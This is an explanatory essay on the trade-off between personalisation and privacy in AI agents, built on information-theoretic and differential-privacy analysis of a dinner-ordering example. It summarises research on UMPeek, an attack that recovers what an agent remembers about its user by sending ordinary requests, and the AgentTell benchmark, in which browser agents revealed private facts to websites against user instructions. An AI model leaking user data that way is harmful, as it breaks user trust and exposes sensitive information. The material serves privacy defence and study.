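# Who observes a personalised AI agent, and whether privacy and personalisation must conflict

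## What a personalised agent's actions reveal, and to whom

A personalised agent is an AI system that chooses actions for a user based on preferences the user has stated or the system has inferred. It might order dinner, book a dentist or reply to an invitation. To do this well over months, it has to retain information about the user. Lin, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents*, survey agents that serve one user over time and revise their memories, prompts, parameters or skills in response to that user's feedback. *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (2025) models the most common current design as an agent that can use everything in the user's connected applications and does not consider the user's privacy preferences.

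*Et Tu, Brute?* (2026) describes the personalisation-privacy paradox, which predates agents and in which people value services that fit their needs but are reluctant to share the data this requires. Agents add a concern about what their actions might reveal, because those actions depend on the data and other people can see some of them.

### The argument that the conflict is inherent

An agent is useful to the extent that it does different things for people who want different things. But if its actions vary with its users' preferences, anyone who sees the actions can infer the preferences. An agent whose actions revealed nothing about those preferences would have to treat everyone alike, so it would not be personalised.

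Inverse reinforcement learning is an established technique for estimating a reward function from a record of behaviour. The reward function is the numerical score that the behaviour seems to maximise. *Preserving the Privacy of Reward Functions in MDPs through Deception* (2024) treats the technique as an attack in which a user encodes preferences as rewards, an agent acts on them, and an observer recovers an approximation of the rewards by watching the agent.

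A more exact version uses regret, the total reward an agent loses compared with always taking the best action for its user. If a wrong dinner loses one point and the agent gets two dinners wrong out of ten, its regret is two. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, consider an onlooker who sees a learner's choices but never its rewards. Suppose the onlooker always guesses that the best action is whatever the learner did last. The onlooker then makes one blind guess at the start and repeats the learner's mistakes one dinner late, so its regret exceeds the learner's by at most one point. Their learner is a person, but the proof uses only the learner's actions and regret, so it also applies to an agent learning a person's tastes. An onlooker who copies the agent's last choice therefore gets better at guessing what suits the user as the agent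 improves.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove that low regret guarantees knowledge of the preferred action and nothing more, which limits what an onlooker can learn. Someone who picks the same dish every night may detest the alternatives or be indifferent among all of them, and both explanations fit the record of their choices equally well.

*Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest recent evidence from working systems that an agent's actions can reveal what it remembers about its user. Its attack program, UMPeek, sends an agent ordinary requests and never asks about its memory. For example, if the agent recommends vegetarian restaurants when the request didn't mention diet, UMPeek repeats the request, then tries a different task, such as arranging catering, again without mentioning diet. Another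 vegetarian choice is evidence that the user is vegetarian, and a meat-heavy one is evidence against it. With at most 16 follow-up requests, UMPeek scored 0.619 on a scale from 0 to 1 that measures both accuracy and completeness, while the best rival attack scored 0.100. On commercial memory services, including Google's and Amazon's, it averaged 0.500 within three requests, using synthetic user histories.

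Li and colleagues then tested three defences against this recovery. Two that vet each reply separately left roughly 65% and 90% of the recovery in place. The third compares the agent's personalised choice with the choice it would have made for a stranger, and withholds the reply once the evidence passes a threshold. This cut the score to 0.187, but the agent did its tasks worse, and no threshold they tested both stopped the recovery and kept full task performance. Three failures don't prove that every defence must fail, but these defences failed for the reason the argument predicts, which is that the difference between a personalised choice and a generic one is often both useful and revealing.

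The short argument leaves out the premise that somebody sees the action and that the user wants to keep the preference from that observer. Abdel Sadek and colleagues give their observer the complete list of the learner's actions. The attacker in Li and colleagues' tests is a collaborator or service provider that the agent is supposed to deal with and that reads the agent's replies. Both sets of results hold for observers in those positions. They don't cover a stranger who sees only a delivery van, and they give no cause for alarm when the observer is the user.

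### One dinner, six observers

Suppose an agent orders dinner from a restaurant with eight dishes. Its user has one of eight dietary requirements, all equally likely as far as an outsider can tell, and each dish suits exactly one requirement. One requirement follows from a kidney disease and another from a religious rule, so the user has some reason to keep theirs private. The agent always orders the dish that suits its user.

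- The user sees the dish, and knew the requirement already.
- A housemate who shares the assistant sees whatever it shows the household. That could be the full order history or just a note that dinner comes at seven.
- The operator, meaning the company that runs the agent, can read the requirement itself if the agent's memory sits on the company's servers. It has no need to infer anything from the order.
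- The restaurant sees the dish, since it has to cook it.
- The card issuer sees the restaurant's name, the time and the amount. If all eight dishes cost the same, the amount is useless as a clue; if every dish has its own price, the amount is as good as the menu.
- A passer-by sees a courier with a closed bag.

An observer is any party that sees something that depends on the agent's actions, inputs or updates, and a channel is what that observer sees. Observers are easy to overlook. *Capable but Careless* (2026) includes a prompt that tells an agent to work out who will read its output before writing it, and reminds it that every invitee can read a calendar event's description and that a shop logs its orders. Different channels can also reveal different things about the same fact. In an example from Lin and colleagues, a scheduling assistant remembers a medical restriction. The cloud host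 can see that the assistant consulted its memory, the booking service sees the time it chose, and a later session may recover the restriction itself from a summary.

Leakage is how much a channel adds to what an observer already knows about the user's preferences. In the dinner example, leakage to the user is zero because the user already knows their own preferences.

### Measuring what an observer learns

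Mutual information measures leakage as the average reduction in the observer's uncertainty about the secret, in bits. One bit is the information gained from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If a colleague is equally likely to drink tea or coffee, someone who looks into the cup learns one bit, and someone who sees only an opaque lid learns nothing. If the café writes the drink on the lid but gets one cup in four wrong, the label provides about 0.19 bits.

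Mutual information is an average, so it can be low even when some users are fully exposed. For example, it is close to zero for a channel that reveals everything about one user in a thousand and nothing about the rest. Differential privacy bounds the worst case instead. It guarantees that changing one person's data changes the probability of any observation by at most a factor of e^ε, up to a small slack δ. *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2014) is the standard textbook on the subject.

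For example, each respondent to a survey about tax evasion might toss a coin in private. On heads, they answer truthfully. On tails, they toss again and answer yes for heads and no for tails. An evader says yes three times in four and an honest taxpayer one time in four, so either answer is at most three times as likely from one as from the other. Epsilon is the natural logarithm of three, about 1.1, and delta is zero. The pollster can still estimate the number of evaders in a large sample by correcting for the coin tosses.

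The noise reduces accuracy, and Gary Howarth of NIST, the American standards agency, says there is no simple answer to how much noise to accept. NIST finalised guidelines on differential privacy guarantees in 2025. The problem is worse for a personalised agent than for a pollster, because errors average out over many people but a dinner order serves one. An agent that chose the order partly at random would sometimes send a dish the user can't eat. The effect on the user therefore depends largely on whose view the guarantee covers. Joint differential privacy covers only what everyone except the person concerned sees, while local differential privacy covers whatever leaves the user's device.

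Lin and colleagues show how restrictive the guarantee can be when it covers the action itself. If evening appointments are unsuitable for a user, the agent never requests one, so the probability of an evening request is zero. For the booking service's view to satisfy differential privacy, the probability of an evening request for an otherwise identical user without the restriction can be at most a fixed multiple of that zero, plus delta, which is tiny in practice. Hiding the restriction from the booking service therefore means giving up almost all evening appointments for everyone. This does no harm if nobody minds coming in the daytime, but it shuts out any users who can only come in the evening.

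That example concerns minimum leakage, the least an observer must learn for the agent to reach a stated quality of service. Anything above the minimum is excess leakage, which a better design could remove without lowering quality. The trade-off binds for a given observer when the minimum is above zero at full quality. An experiment can therefore find leakage without showing that the trade-off binds, as two recent benchmarks illustrate.

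*AgentTell* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that operate a web browser. The user tells the agent not to disclose personal details to any website. The agent then reads a private fact on one site, such as the user's position in a trade union, and goes to a second site to register for an event. There it can sign up through the union or choose "Continue without an organization". Both routes complete the task equally well, so anything the choice reveals to the second site is unnecessary disclosure. Across 100 tasks of this kind, agents that had read a private fact took the revealing route in 61.1% of sessions.

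*LUNAR* (2026), a benchmark built on logs of user behaviour, found that models with higher personalisation scores tended to protect privacy less. At least part of this pattern is a matter of design rather than an inherent conflict. Six models did well on both measures, and some others scored low on privacy partly because they spelled out more of the user's behaviour than they needed to.

### Whether the recipient ought to know

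Counting the bits an agent reveals does not settle whether revealing them is wrong. Contextual integrity, a theory set out in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004), holds that a flow of information is acceptable when it fits the norms of its context, including who receives the information and for what purpose. The same disclosure can be appropriate in one context and inappropriate in another (Ebead, Formanek and Leibo, 2026, *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity*). For example, it may be appropriate to tell kitchen staff about a nut allergy but not to tell an employer. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) reports a dispute over how well the theory fits agents, because one instruction can send an agent through many contexts at once, some of which have no settled norms yet.

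Even if personalisation requires giving up some privacy to the restaurant, people may not mind. Any harm may come from an observer who learns less but has no legitimate reason to learn it.

The position paper *Privacy in Personalized AI Is a System Property* (Salha-Galvan and Xu, 2026) distinguishes four kinds of leakage that discussions of personalisation often treat as one. It reports no measurements. Data-access leakage occurs when a system retrieves or shares private information beyond what the task needs or the user expects, such as by opening medical records to recommend a restaurant. Inferential leakage occurs when the system deduces a sensitive fact that the user never gave it. Behavioural leakage is what other people can learn from the system's outputs and actions. Compositional leakage occurs when pieces of information that are harmless separately reveal something sensitive together,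 as when a calendar entry, an old conversation and a series of recommendations show that someone is having medical treatment.

The categories overlap, as Salha-Galvan and Xu intend. They are useful here because the argument for inherence concerns behavioural leakage, with compositional leakage as its extension over time. An operator that reads the user's whole mailbox to choose a dinner has a data-access problem, which can't be justified by that argument. Removing access to the mailbox would still leave the restaurant able to see the dish. Salha-Galvan and Xu also warn against confusing the claim that "the model is differentially private" with the claim that "the system protects the user's privacy", since evidence for one doesn't establish the other.

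They ask auditors to specify which data a system may access or infer, for what purpose, and which components or observers may receive it. Applied to a single agent, that request leads to an assessment in six steps:

1. State the secret. "The user's dietary requirement" will do; "the user's privacy" is too vague to test.
2. Name an observer from whom the user wants it kept.
3. Write down that observer's channel, as narrowly as the facts allow: the dish, or only its price.
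4. Calculate the minimum leakage through that channel at the quality of service the user expects.
5. If the minimum is above zero, look for an escape, such as a different route for the order or moving the computation onto the user's own device, and check which observers it removes.
6. Allow for accumulation, since the same observer may see a hundred dinners, and the restaurant and the card issuer may compare records.

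## Calculating the least an observer must learn

To measure how much an agent leaks, let T be the user's preference, A the agent's action and O the observer's view. The agent's policy gives the probability of each action for each preference. A view function g maps the action to what the observer sees, so O = g(A). For the restaurant, g leaves the order unchanged. For the card issuer, it keeps only the price, and for the passer-by, it maps every order to the same closed bag.

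The observer's uncertainty about T at the start is the entropy H(T). With eight equally likely requirements this is 3 bits, because three yes-or-no questions single one out. Some uncertainty, H(T|O), may remain after the observer has had its view. Leakage is the difference:

I(T;O) = H(T) − H(T|O)

### Why a partial view never reveals more than the action

The view depends on the preference only through the action. Anyone who saw the whole action could work out g(A) for themselves, so they would know at least as much as the observer. This is the data-processing inequality, I(T;O) ≤ I(T;A). To prove it, split what the action reveals into two parts:

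I(T;A) = I(T;O) + I(T;A|O)

The last term is what the full order would add for someone who already had the view. It can't be negative, so the first term can't exceed the total.

*Tunable Measures for Information Leakage and Applications to Privacy-Utility Tradeoffs* (Liao, Kosut and colleagues, 2018) proves the inequality for a family of leakage measures. It also shows that leakage is at most the logarithm of the number of different views, which is a useful bound in an audit. For example, a card issuer that can only tell cheap orders from expensive ones learns at most one bit per order, whatever policy the agent follows.

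All this assumes that A includes everything the observer can see that depends on the preference. If the agent takes longer to order for users with complicated diets, and the restaurant notices the delay, then the delay belongs in A. An auditor who leaves it out will get a number that is too low.

In the dinner example, each of the eight requirements has one suitable dish, so only one policy gives perfect service. The restaurant sees the dish, identifies the requirement and learns 3 bits. If the menu has two price bands with four dishes in each, the card issuer can narrow the eight requirements to four. That leaves 2 bits of uncertainty, so it learns 1 bit. The passer-by sees the same bag every time and learns nothing. Because no other policy gives perfect service, these are the least each observer can learn.

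### How much privacy a wrong dinner buys

The agent could confuse the restaurant by sometimes ordering the wrong dish. Let D be the share of dinners it gets wrong. Finding the smallest leakage for a given D is a problem from data compression. Rate-distortion theory gives the fewest bits that can describe something when a set amount of error is allowed. In *Privacy Against Statistical Inference* (2012), Calmon and Fawaz adapt the theory to a user who must disclose something useful to a curious recipient. They prove that finding the best policy is a convex optimisation problem, so standard software can solve it for any finite list of preferences and actions.

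For n equally likely requirements with one suitable dish each, there is a formula. Kalantari, Sankar and Sarwate (2016), in *Robust Privacy-Utility Tradeoffs under Differential Privacy and Hamming Distortion*, prove that

minimum leakage = log n − H(D) − D log(n − 1)

where the logarithms are to base 2 and H(D) is the uncertainty, in bits, about an event of probability D. The formula holds until D reaches (n − 1)/n, and beyond that the minimum is zero.

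The proof uses Fano's inequality, which limits how uncertain the restaurant can remain. Suppose the restaurant guesses that the user has whichever requirement the dish suits. This guess is wrong with probability D, so learning whether it was wrong would give the restaurant at most H(D) bits. If it was wrong, learning which of the other n − 1 requirements was the true one would give at most log(n − 1) more bits. This happens with probability D, so the remaining uncertainty is at most H(D) + D log(n − 1). Subtracting this from log n gives the formula. An agent reaches the minimum by ordering the right dish with probability 1 − D and otherwise choosing one of the wrong dishes at random, with equal probability.

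With eight dishes, the restaurant must learn about 2.25 bits if 10% of dinners are wrong and 1.49 bits if 25% are. The second case is a poor trade for the user, who gets the wrong dinner one evening in four and still reveals about half the information about their choice. The figure falls to zero only when the agent orders at random and gets seven dinners in eight wrong.

The card issuer needs a separate calculation because it sees only the price band. Only mistakes in the opposite band mislead it, so the agent must put all its mistakes there to reach the minimum of 1 − H(D), which is 0.53 bits when the agent is wrong 10% of the time. No single policy reaches the minimum for both observers. Spreading the errors evenly over all seven wrong dishes limits the restaurant to 2.25 bits, but the card issuer then learns 0.68 bits. If the errors all fall in the opposite band, the card issuer learns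 only 0.53 bits, but the restaurant learns 2.33. Anyone claiming that an agent leaks as little as possible therefore has to specify the observer.

### The cap on correct private actions

Differential privacy leads to a different limit. *Extremal Mechanisms for Local Differential Privacy* (Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath, 2014) studies the local version, in which changing the requirement may alter the probability of any dish by at most a factor of e^ε.

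Let q be the probability that a user gets the right dish, and take it to be the same for everyone. A vegan gets the vegan dish with probability q. The guarantee then requires the agent to order the vegan dish for each other kind of user with probability at least q/e^ε. The same goes for every dish on the menu. So any one user gets the right dish with probability q and each of the n − 1 wrong ones with probability at least q/e^ε. These can't add up to more than 1:

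q + (n − 1)q/e^ε ≤ 1, and so q ≤ e^ε/(e^ε + n − 1)

If q differs between users, averaging over them gives the same cap. With eight dishes, the agent is right at most 28% of the time at an epsilon of 1 and 74% at an epsilon of 3. The coin-toss survey about tax evasion had an epsilon of about 1.1 and got a true answer from three people in four, because it had only two possible answers. At the same epsilon, an agent choosing among eight dishes is right at most three times in ten.

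Rearranging the cap gives the smallest epsilon compatible with a given error rate D, which Kalantari and colleagues state as ln((n − 1)(1 − D)/D). This table lists that epsilon alongside the minimum leakage in bits for the eight-dish menu.

| Dinners wrong | Least the restaurant learns | Least the card issuer learns | Smallest epsilon for the restaurant's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3 bits | 1 bit | none is large enough |
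| 1% | 2.89 bits | 0.92 bits | 6.5 |
| 10% | 2.25 bits | 0.53 bits | 4.1 |
| 25% | 1.49 bits | 0.19 bits | 3.0 |
| 50% | 0.60 bits | 0 bits | 1.9 |
| 87.5% | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 |

### Three verdicts

Errors matter only if full quality leaks something to begin with. Comparing the agent's actual leakage with the minimum at full quality gives one of three verdicts for each observer:

- **No trade-off.** The minimum is zero and the agent achieves it.
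- **Excess leakage only.** The minimum is zero but the agent leaks anyway.
- **Binding trade-off.** The minimum is above zero. The agent may still leak more than it has to, for example by adding the diagnosis to an order that needed only the dish.

We can test whether the minimum is zero by listing the actions that would fully serve the user under each preference, as Liao and colleagues do when they require every output to fall within a set of acceptable ones. We then list what the observer would see for each action. The minimum is zero exactly when some view appears on the list for every preference, because the agent can then always produce that view and the observer learns nothing. Otherwise, any view the agent produces while fully serving one user rules out at least one other preference.

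The bag is on every user's list, so the agent can satisfy them all without the passer-by learning anything. No dish is on more than one list, so the agent can't satisfy every user without revealing something about their preferences to the restaurant. The same is true of the card issuer, but only because of the menu. If the restaurant sold every dish in a small and a large portion, one in each price band, and users didn't mind which they got, the agent could always order from the cheaper band and the card issuer would learn nothing.

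The minimum is zero only if some view suits all users, and overlap between pairs isn't enough. Take three equally likely users and three dishes, each of which suits a different pair of them. No dish suits all three users, so the minimum is above zero. An agent that always orders the same dish for a given user leaks at least 0.92 bits. If it tosses a coin between each user's two suitable dishes, it leaks 0.58 bits, which is the minimum, and every user still gets a suitable dish. Randomness lowers quality only when it leads to actions that don't suit the user.

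Under strict differential privacy, where delta is zero, a finite epsilon requires that any view possible for one user be possible for all. An agent at full quality never makes a mistake, so it can use only views that are on every user's list. If such a view exists, an epsilon of zero is achievable. Otherwise, no finite epsilon is. The booking example in Lin and colleagues is restricted to daytime appointments for the same reason.

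AgentTell, the browser benchmark, clearly shows excess leakage, because its general option is a view common to all users and the minimum leakage is therefore zero. Shahriar and colleagues found that agents clicked the option that gave their secret away in 61.1% of sessions, but clicked the same option in only 1.2% when they held a different secret. The first figure is about 50 times the second, and a guarantee that allowed such a ratio would need an epsilon of at least 3.9. Agents that had read no secret chose the general option 87.2% of the time, against 31.2% for those that had. Agents did better with some kinds of secret, such as the user's health provider, which they avoided revealing in 88.1% of sessions by typing the details in by hand.

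Auditors can estimate the actual leakage from any agent with a short list of actions by running it many times for each preference and counting what the observer sees. Free text has too many possible outputs to count. *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) uses a neural network to estimate the mutual information between an agent's output and a sensitive variable. The network learns to distinguish real pairs of outputs and sensitive values from randomly shuffled ones, and the better it does, the higher the estimate. The method approaches the true value from below, so a low estimate may only mean that the network was weak.

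### When the secret lies behind the preference

Some users wouldn't mind the restaurant knowing that they eat low-salt food, but would mind it knowing about their kidney disease. The disease, S, affects the order only through the preference, T, so by the data-processing inequality the dish reveals no more about S than it does about T. But if each preference needs its own dish, full quality is possible without leaking anything about the disease only if the disease and the preference are statistically independent.

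Research on perfect privacy has a less demanding goal, which is to disclose something useful about the preference and nothing about the secret. Whether this is possible depends on a table with one column for each preference, listing the probability of each value of the secret among people with that preference. *On Perfect Privacy and Maximal Correlation* (Rassouli and Gündüz, 2017) shows that perfect privacy is possible if and only if the columns are linearly dependent. Two different blends of preferences then contain the same mix of secrets, so the observer can learn which blend a user belongs to without learning anything about the secret. Perfect privacy is always possible when there are more preferences than values of the secret.

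In the worked example, the secret has two possible values and there are four possible preferences, held by 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 of people. The secret has its first value for 30%, 80%, 50% and 40% of the people in these groups, respectively, or 46.25% of people overall. The best disclosure uses three labels, and exactly 46.25% of the people under each label have that value of the secret. The labels convey 0.91 of the 1.75 bits in the preference. An agent could therefore pass on about half the information about this preference without revealing anything about the secret, which is useful but far from full quality.

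An agent with access to the secret can hide it better. Rassouli and Gündüz prove that when the secret and the preference are correlated and jointly follow a normal distribution, a mechanism can achieve perfect privacy if it has access to both, but not if it has access only to the preference. *Extended Functional Representation Lemma* (2024) treats the two cases as separate design problems for this reason.

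In a small example, half of an agent's users have a kidney disease. Three quarters of those with the disease want the low-salt dish, and so do one quarter of the rest. An agent that has only each user's preference can't give the restaurant any useful information without leaking something about the disease, so if it must leak nothing, it orders the right dish only half the time. An agent that also has the diagnosis can order low-salt food for exactly half of each group, starting with the users who want it. The restaurant then learns nothing about anyone's health, and three users in four get the dish they wanted. Withholding data from an agent can therefore make it worse at protecting users from outsiders, but giving it the diagnosis exposes that diagnosis to anyone who can read the agent's memory.

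### What the observer already knows

The figure of 3 bits holds only if all eight requirements are equally likely. If 65% of users are vegetarian and each of the other seven requirements applies to 5%, the restaurant learns an average of 1.92 bits at perfect service, because users' requirements are easier to predict. A vegetarian's order then reveals only 0.62 bits, but an order from a user with any other requirement reveals 4.32, more than the 3 bits each order revealed when all eight were equally likely.

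Zero leakage also appears to require fewer errors, because the agent can order the vegetarian dish for everyone and be wrong 35% of the time instead of 87.5%. Kalantari and colleagues prove that no policy with fewer errors brings the mutual information down to zero. But the 35% is an average over vegetarians, who always get a dinner they can eat, and everyone else, who never do. Differential privacy can have a similar effect. While the permitted error rate is below the share of the rarest group, knowing how common each requirement is doesn't help the agent. Above that level, the best policy may be to stop ordering the rarest dishes. Anyone who judges an agent by its average error rate should therefore also check which people get the wrong dinners.

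Epsilon is a property of the policy and does not depend on what the observer knows. Wang, Ying and Zhang (2014), in *On the Relation Between Identifiability, Differential Privacy and Mutual-Information Privacy*, stress that this makes it a relative guarantee. It limits what an observer can add to its existing knowledge, so an observer who was nearly sure beforehand may still identify the secret. They also show that uneven probabilities can lower the epsilon needed for a given error rate by at most the logarithm of the ratio between the most and least likely values. In the vegetarian example, that limit is ln 13, or about 2.6.

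Observers also have information about the particular user. Shahriar and colleagues therefore condition every calculation on what a website already knows from sources such as cookies and request headers. Facts already determined by that information don't count as secrets. Background knowledge usually reduces leakage because it leaves less to learn, but it can also increase leakage. For example, hearing someone order "the same as table four" reveals what they ordered only if the listener can see table four.

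The calculations so far also assume that the observer knows the agent's policy. Calmon and Fawaz make this assumption explicitly and describe it as the worst case. An observer who is wrong about the policy draws worse conclusions, and so may learn less than the calculated figure. Relying on this would be unwise. The attacker in Li and colleagues' tests had a public description of the agent's tasks and no information about its model, hidden prompts or method of personalisation, yet it still recovered much of what the agent remembered. Randomness is safer protection, because an observer who knows that the agent uses a random draw still doesn't know the result of the draw.

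### Average and worst case

Mutual information is an average, so a different measure can give a very different answer. Suppose one of the eight dishes costs €20 and the other seven cost €12, with all requirements again equally likely. The card issuer learns only 0.54 bits on average, but if the user buys the €20 dish, it learns their exact requirement.

*An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (Issa, Wagner and Kamath, 2018) introduced maximal leakage, which measures the factor by which an observer's view raises the chance of correctly guessing a fact about the user, for whichever fact the view helps most with. The calculation takes the highest probability with which any user produces each view, adds these probabilities together and takes the base-2 logarithm of the sum. For the two prices, the sum is 1 + 1 = 2, so the leakage is 1 bit. The result depends on which preferences are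 possible, not on how common they are.

Maximal leakage still averages over what the observer might see. The pointwise version, which *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage via Generalized Gain Functions* (2022) discusses, measures leakage from a single observation, giving 3 bits for a €20 payment and 0.19 for a €12 one. So the same card statement leaks 0.54, 1 or 3 bits depending on the measure. For a user with a rare and sensitive condition, the pointwise figure is the relevant one.

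The two measures can differ widely even when every user is in the same position. At an epsilon of 1, the agent that is right 28% of the time leaks 0.12 bits by mutual information and 1.16 bits by maximal leakage. A restaurant that guesses from the dish will be right 28% of the time instead of 12.5%, which more than doubles its chances, but it will still usually be wrong.

The choice of metric affects how much leakage is measured more than whether any is found. If the mutual information between the observer's view and the preference is zero, the two are statistically independent, and *Principal Inertia Components and Applications* (2017) points out that privacy is then perfect under any metric. However, measures based on the effort of guessing can be zero even when the observer has learned something. If 90% of users have no allergy and an order lowers that probability to 60% for one of them,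 "no allergy" is still the best guess. *Privacy Against Brute-Force Inference Attacks* (2019) proves that under such a measure some information can always be released at zero leakage if the values of the secret all have different probabilities. An auditor should therefore test for independence before declaring that there is no trade-off.

What an epsilon guarantees also depends on what counts as a single change. If a change covers the whole preference, as in the dinner example, mutual information can't exceed 1.44 bits per unit of epsilon. If it covers one entry in a long record, there is no such limit. Calmon and Fawaz prove this with a database in which people's entries change together in blocks of k. Noise hides any one entry, but the observer can round the published count to the nearest multiple of k and recover the true count with probability 1 − e^(−kε/2). With an epsilon of 0.1 and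 blocks of 100, that is 99.3%. A user's history has the same structure if kidney disease explains a hundred recorded choices, so a guarantee that protects each choice separately may do little to protect the diagnosis.

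## Checking what the user and other users of the same model see

Suppose the agent shows its choice only to the person it serves. A vegan asks for dinner and gets a vegan one. As with the eight-dish menu, leakage to the user is zero, however closely the agent fits its choices to them. An agent may occasionally work out something its user hadn't noticed, in which case the user learns something from the order, but nobody else does.

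This seems too obvious to need a theorem, but differential privacy in its usual form rules it out, because the guarantee covers everything a system outputs, including the dinner it delivers to the person whose diet is being protected.

### The cost of hiding a user's preference from the user

*Differentially Private Contextual Linear Bandits* (Shariff and Sheffet, 2018) works out how much this worsens the agent's performance. A contextual bandit is a model of learning by trial and error. In each round a user arrives with a context, which is what the agent knows about them, such as search terms and past purchases. The agent picks an action and sees a reward, such as whether the user bought the product it suggested. Over n rounds it tries to keep its regret low, where regret is the total reward it misses by not always picking the best action.

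Shariff and Sheffet prove that any agent satisfying standard differential privacy, with an epsilon below ln 2 (about 0.69) and a delta below 0.25, has regret proportional to n, so its average performance stays a fixed distance below the best possible, however many users it serves.

The proof needs only two kinds of user and two dishes. Tonight's user is a vegan or a meat-eater with equal probability, and each wants a different dish. Let p be the probability that the agent orders the vegan dish for a vegan, and q the probability that it orders the vegan dish for a meat-eater. Tonight's order is part of the output, so the guarantee applies to it:

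p ≤ e^ε q + δ

With epsilon below ln 2, e^ε is less than 2, so p is less than 2q + 0.25 and q is more than (p − 0.25)/2. The agent errs with probability 1 − p for a vegan and q for a meat-eater. Its average error is therefore

½[(1 − p) + q] > ½[(1 − p) + (p − 0.25)/2] = ½[0.875 − p/2]

The right-hand side is smallest when p is 1, where it equals 0.1875. Over a thousand evenings, the agent should expect to order at least 187 wrong dinners. (Shariff and Sheffet settle for a looser figure of one in eight, which is enough for their purpose.)

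The argument doesn't involve learning. Even an agent that knows exactly how much every kind of user likes every dish makes these mistakes, because the guarantee stops it from acting on what it knows about the current user. The limits on epsilon and delta are also there for convenience. The guarantee must hold with the two users swapped as well, and adding the two inequalities gives a minimum error of (1 − δ)/(1 + e^ε). This is 25% at the theorem's limits and 4.7% when epsilon is 3 and delta is zero. Whenever delta is zero, the minimum follows from applying the eight-dish menu's cap on correct private actions to a menu of two. A larger epsilon makes the mistakes rarer, but the regret still grows in proportion to n.

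This theorem shows that personalisation and privacy conflict when the guarantee treats the user as someone to hide from, not that they always conflict. It also applies fully when a third party sees each dinner, as the restaurant does.

### Leaving the user out of the guarantee

Joint differential privacy makes the obvious repair. Take two sets of data, D and D′, that differ only in one person's entry. For every such pair, and for every set S of possible results for everyone else, it requires that

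Pr[others' results under D are in S] ≤ e^ε Pr[others' results under D′ are in S] + δ

The person's own result does not appear in the formula, so that result can depend on their data without limit. In the bandit model, the condition covers every action after the person's round. It does not need to cover earlier actions because the agent chose them before the person arrived.

Co-users are people whose data trains the same model. The guarantee covers everything a person's co-users see, taken together, so it holds even if they all pool what they see to work out that person's diet. This matters in practice because one attacker can open many accounts. The guarantee does not cover what the person discloses directly, for example by posting a photograph of a meal. It also assumes that everyone trusts the operator with the raw data, and keeping the data from the operator as well makes regret considerably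 higher.

*Truthful Linear Regression* (Cummings, Ioannidis and Ligett, 2018) uses the same definition in order to pay people for reporting data honestly. Under standard differential privacy, a person's payment would be nearly the same whatever they reported, so it couldn't reward honesty. This definition lets each person's payment depend on their own report, provided nobody else sees the payment.

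Shariff and Sheffet's definition protects only a single round, so for someone who orders dinner every night, the epsilon for a year can reach 365 times the epsilon for one night.

### Learning from everyone without exposing anyone

An agent that already had information on which dish suits each requirement could serve each user without using anyone else's data, so the minimum leakage to co-users is zero. But agents have to learn what suits people, largely from other people's data.

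Shariff and Sheffet's agent describes each action for the current user by a list of d numbers, or features. It models the expected reward as a weighted sum of these features, with the same unknown weights for every user. Two users get different suggestions because their contexts produce different features. The agent needs only two running totals to estimate the weights by regression, so it never has to look up an individual's record again. One total records which combinations of features it has tried, and the other records how those trials turned out.

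The agent uses a binary tree to add random noise to these totals. The leaves are single rounds, the next level holds sums over pairs of rounds, the next sums over fours, and so on, and each sum gets its own noise. The total for the first seven rounds is then the sum for rounds 1 to 4, plus the sum for rounds 5 and 6, plus round 7. With a million rounds, each person's record enters at most 21 sums, and the agent can build any running total from at most 21 of them. If the agent instead added noise once to each person's record, the errors would accumulate as the records did. If it added fresh noise to every new total, each person's record would enter up to n released totals, and each total would need far more noise.

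When a user arrives, the agent does the following:

1. It estimates the weights from the noisy totals.
2. It reads the user's context exactly, with no noise.
3. For each possible action, it calculates the highest reward that is still plausible, allowing for both ordinary uncertainty and the added noise.
4. It takes the action with the highest such figure and shows it to that user alone.
5. It adds the result to the tree.

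The second step personalises the agent, and standard differential privacy forbids this step. The third step makes the agent try options it knows little about, which is how it keeps learning.

Ignoring logarithmic factors, the regret is of order √n · d^(3/4)/√ε. Since √n grows more slowly than n, the average loss per user shrinks towards zero, whereas under the standard guarantee it never falls below a fixed level. But the loss can shrink slowly. In a simulation with five features, 25 actions and an epsilon of 1, the private agents' regret levelled off within 20 million rounds, while the non-private agent's regret was too small to distinguish from the axis of the graph. The theorem therefore offers little assurance to a service with a few thousand users.

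*Near-Optimal Private Learning in Linear Contextual Bandits* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) greatly improves the bound and describes joint privacy as adding almost no regret. The agent first privately learns how to rescale the data, then fits the weights to the rescaled data. With only a few possible actions, its regret is of order √(dn) + d^(3/2)/ε. Epsilon appears only in the second term, which does not grow with √n.

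If we ignore constants and logarithms, then with five features, an epsilon of 0.1 and a million users, the part of the regret due to privacy is about 10,600 in Shariff and Sheffet's bound and 112 in Chen and colleagues' newer one. With a hundred times as many users, the first figure grows tenfold and the second stays the same. It makes sense that the second doesn't grow, because the noise needed to hide one person in a total stays about the same size even as the total grows. However, Chen and colleagues assume that users' contexts arrive at random from a fixed distribution, whereas Shariff and Sheffet's bound holds for any sequence, even one an adversary has chosen.

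### The billboard lemma

*Private Matchings and Allocations* (Hsu, Huang and colleagues, 2013) explains why this kind of design works. The operator computes a message from everyone's data, with enough noise to satisfy standard differential privacy, and posts it on a billboard. Each person then gets their own result by combining the message with only their own data. The billboard lemma states that the results together satisfy joint differential privacy, with the same epsilon and delta.

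To prove this, suppose one user's data changes and everyone else's stays the same. The other users' results depend only on the message and their own data, which is fixed, so any fact about those results is a fact about the message. The guarantee on the message already limits how much the probability of such a fact can change.

For the dinner agent, the billboard could be a noisy table of each dish's average rating among people with each dietary requirement. The agent looks up the row for its user's requirement and orders the highest-rated dish. Strangers can read the whole table without learning much about anyone. Hsu and colleagues count a 2009 film recommender by Frank McSherry and Ilya Mironov as an early example of the method.

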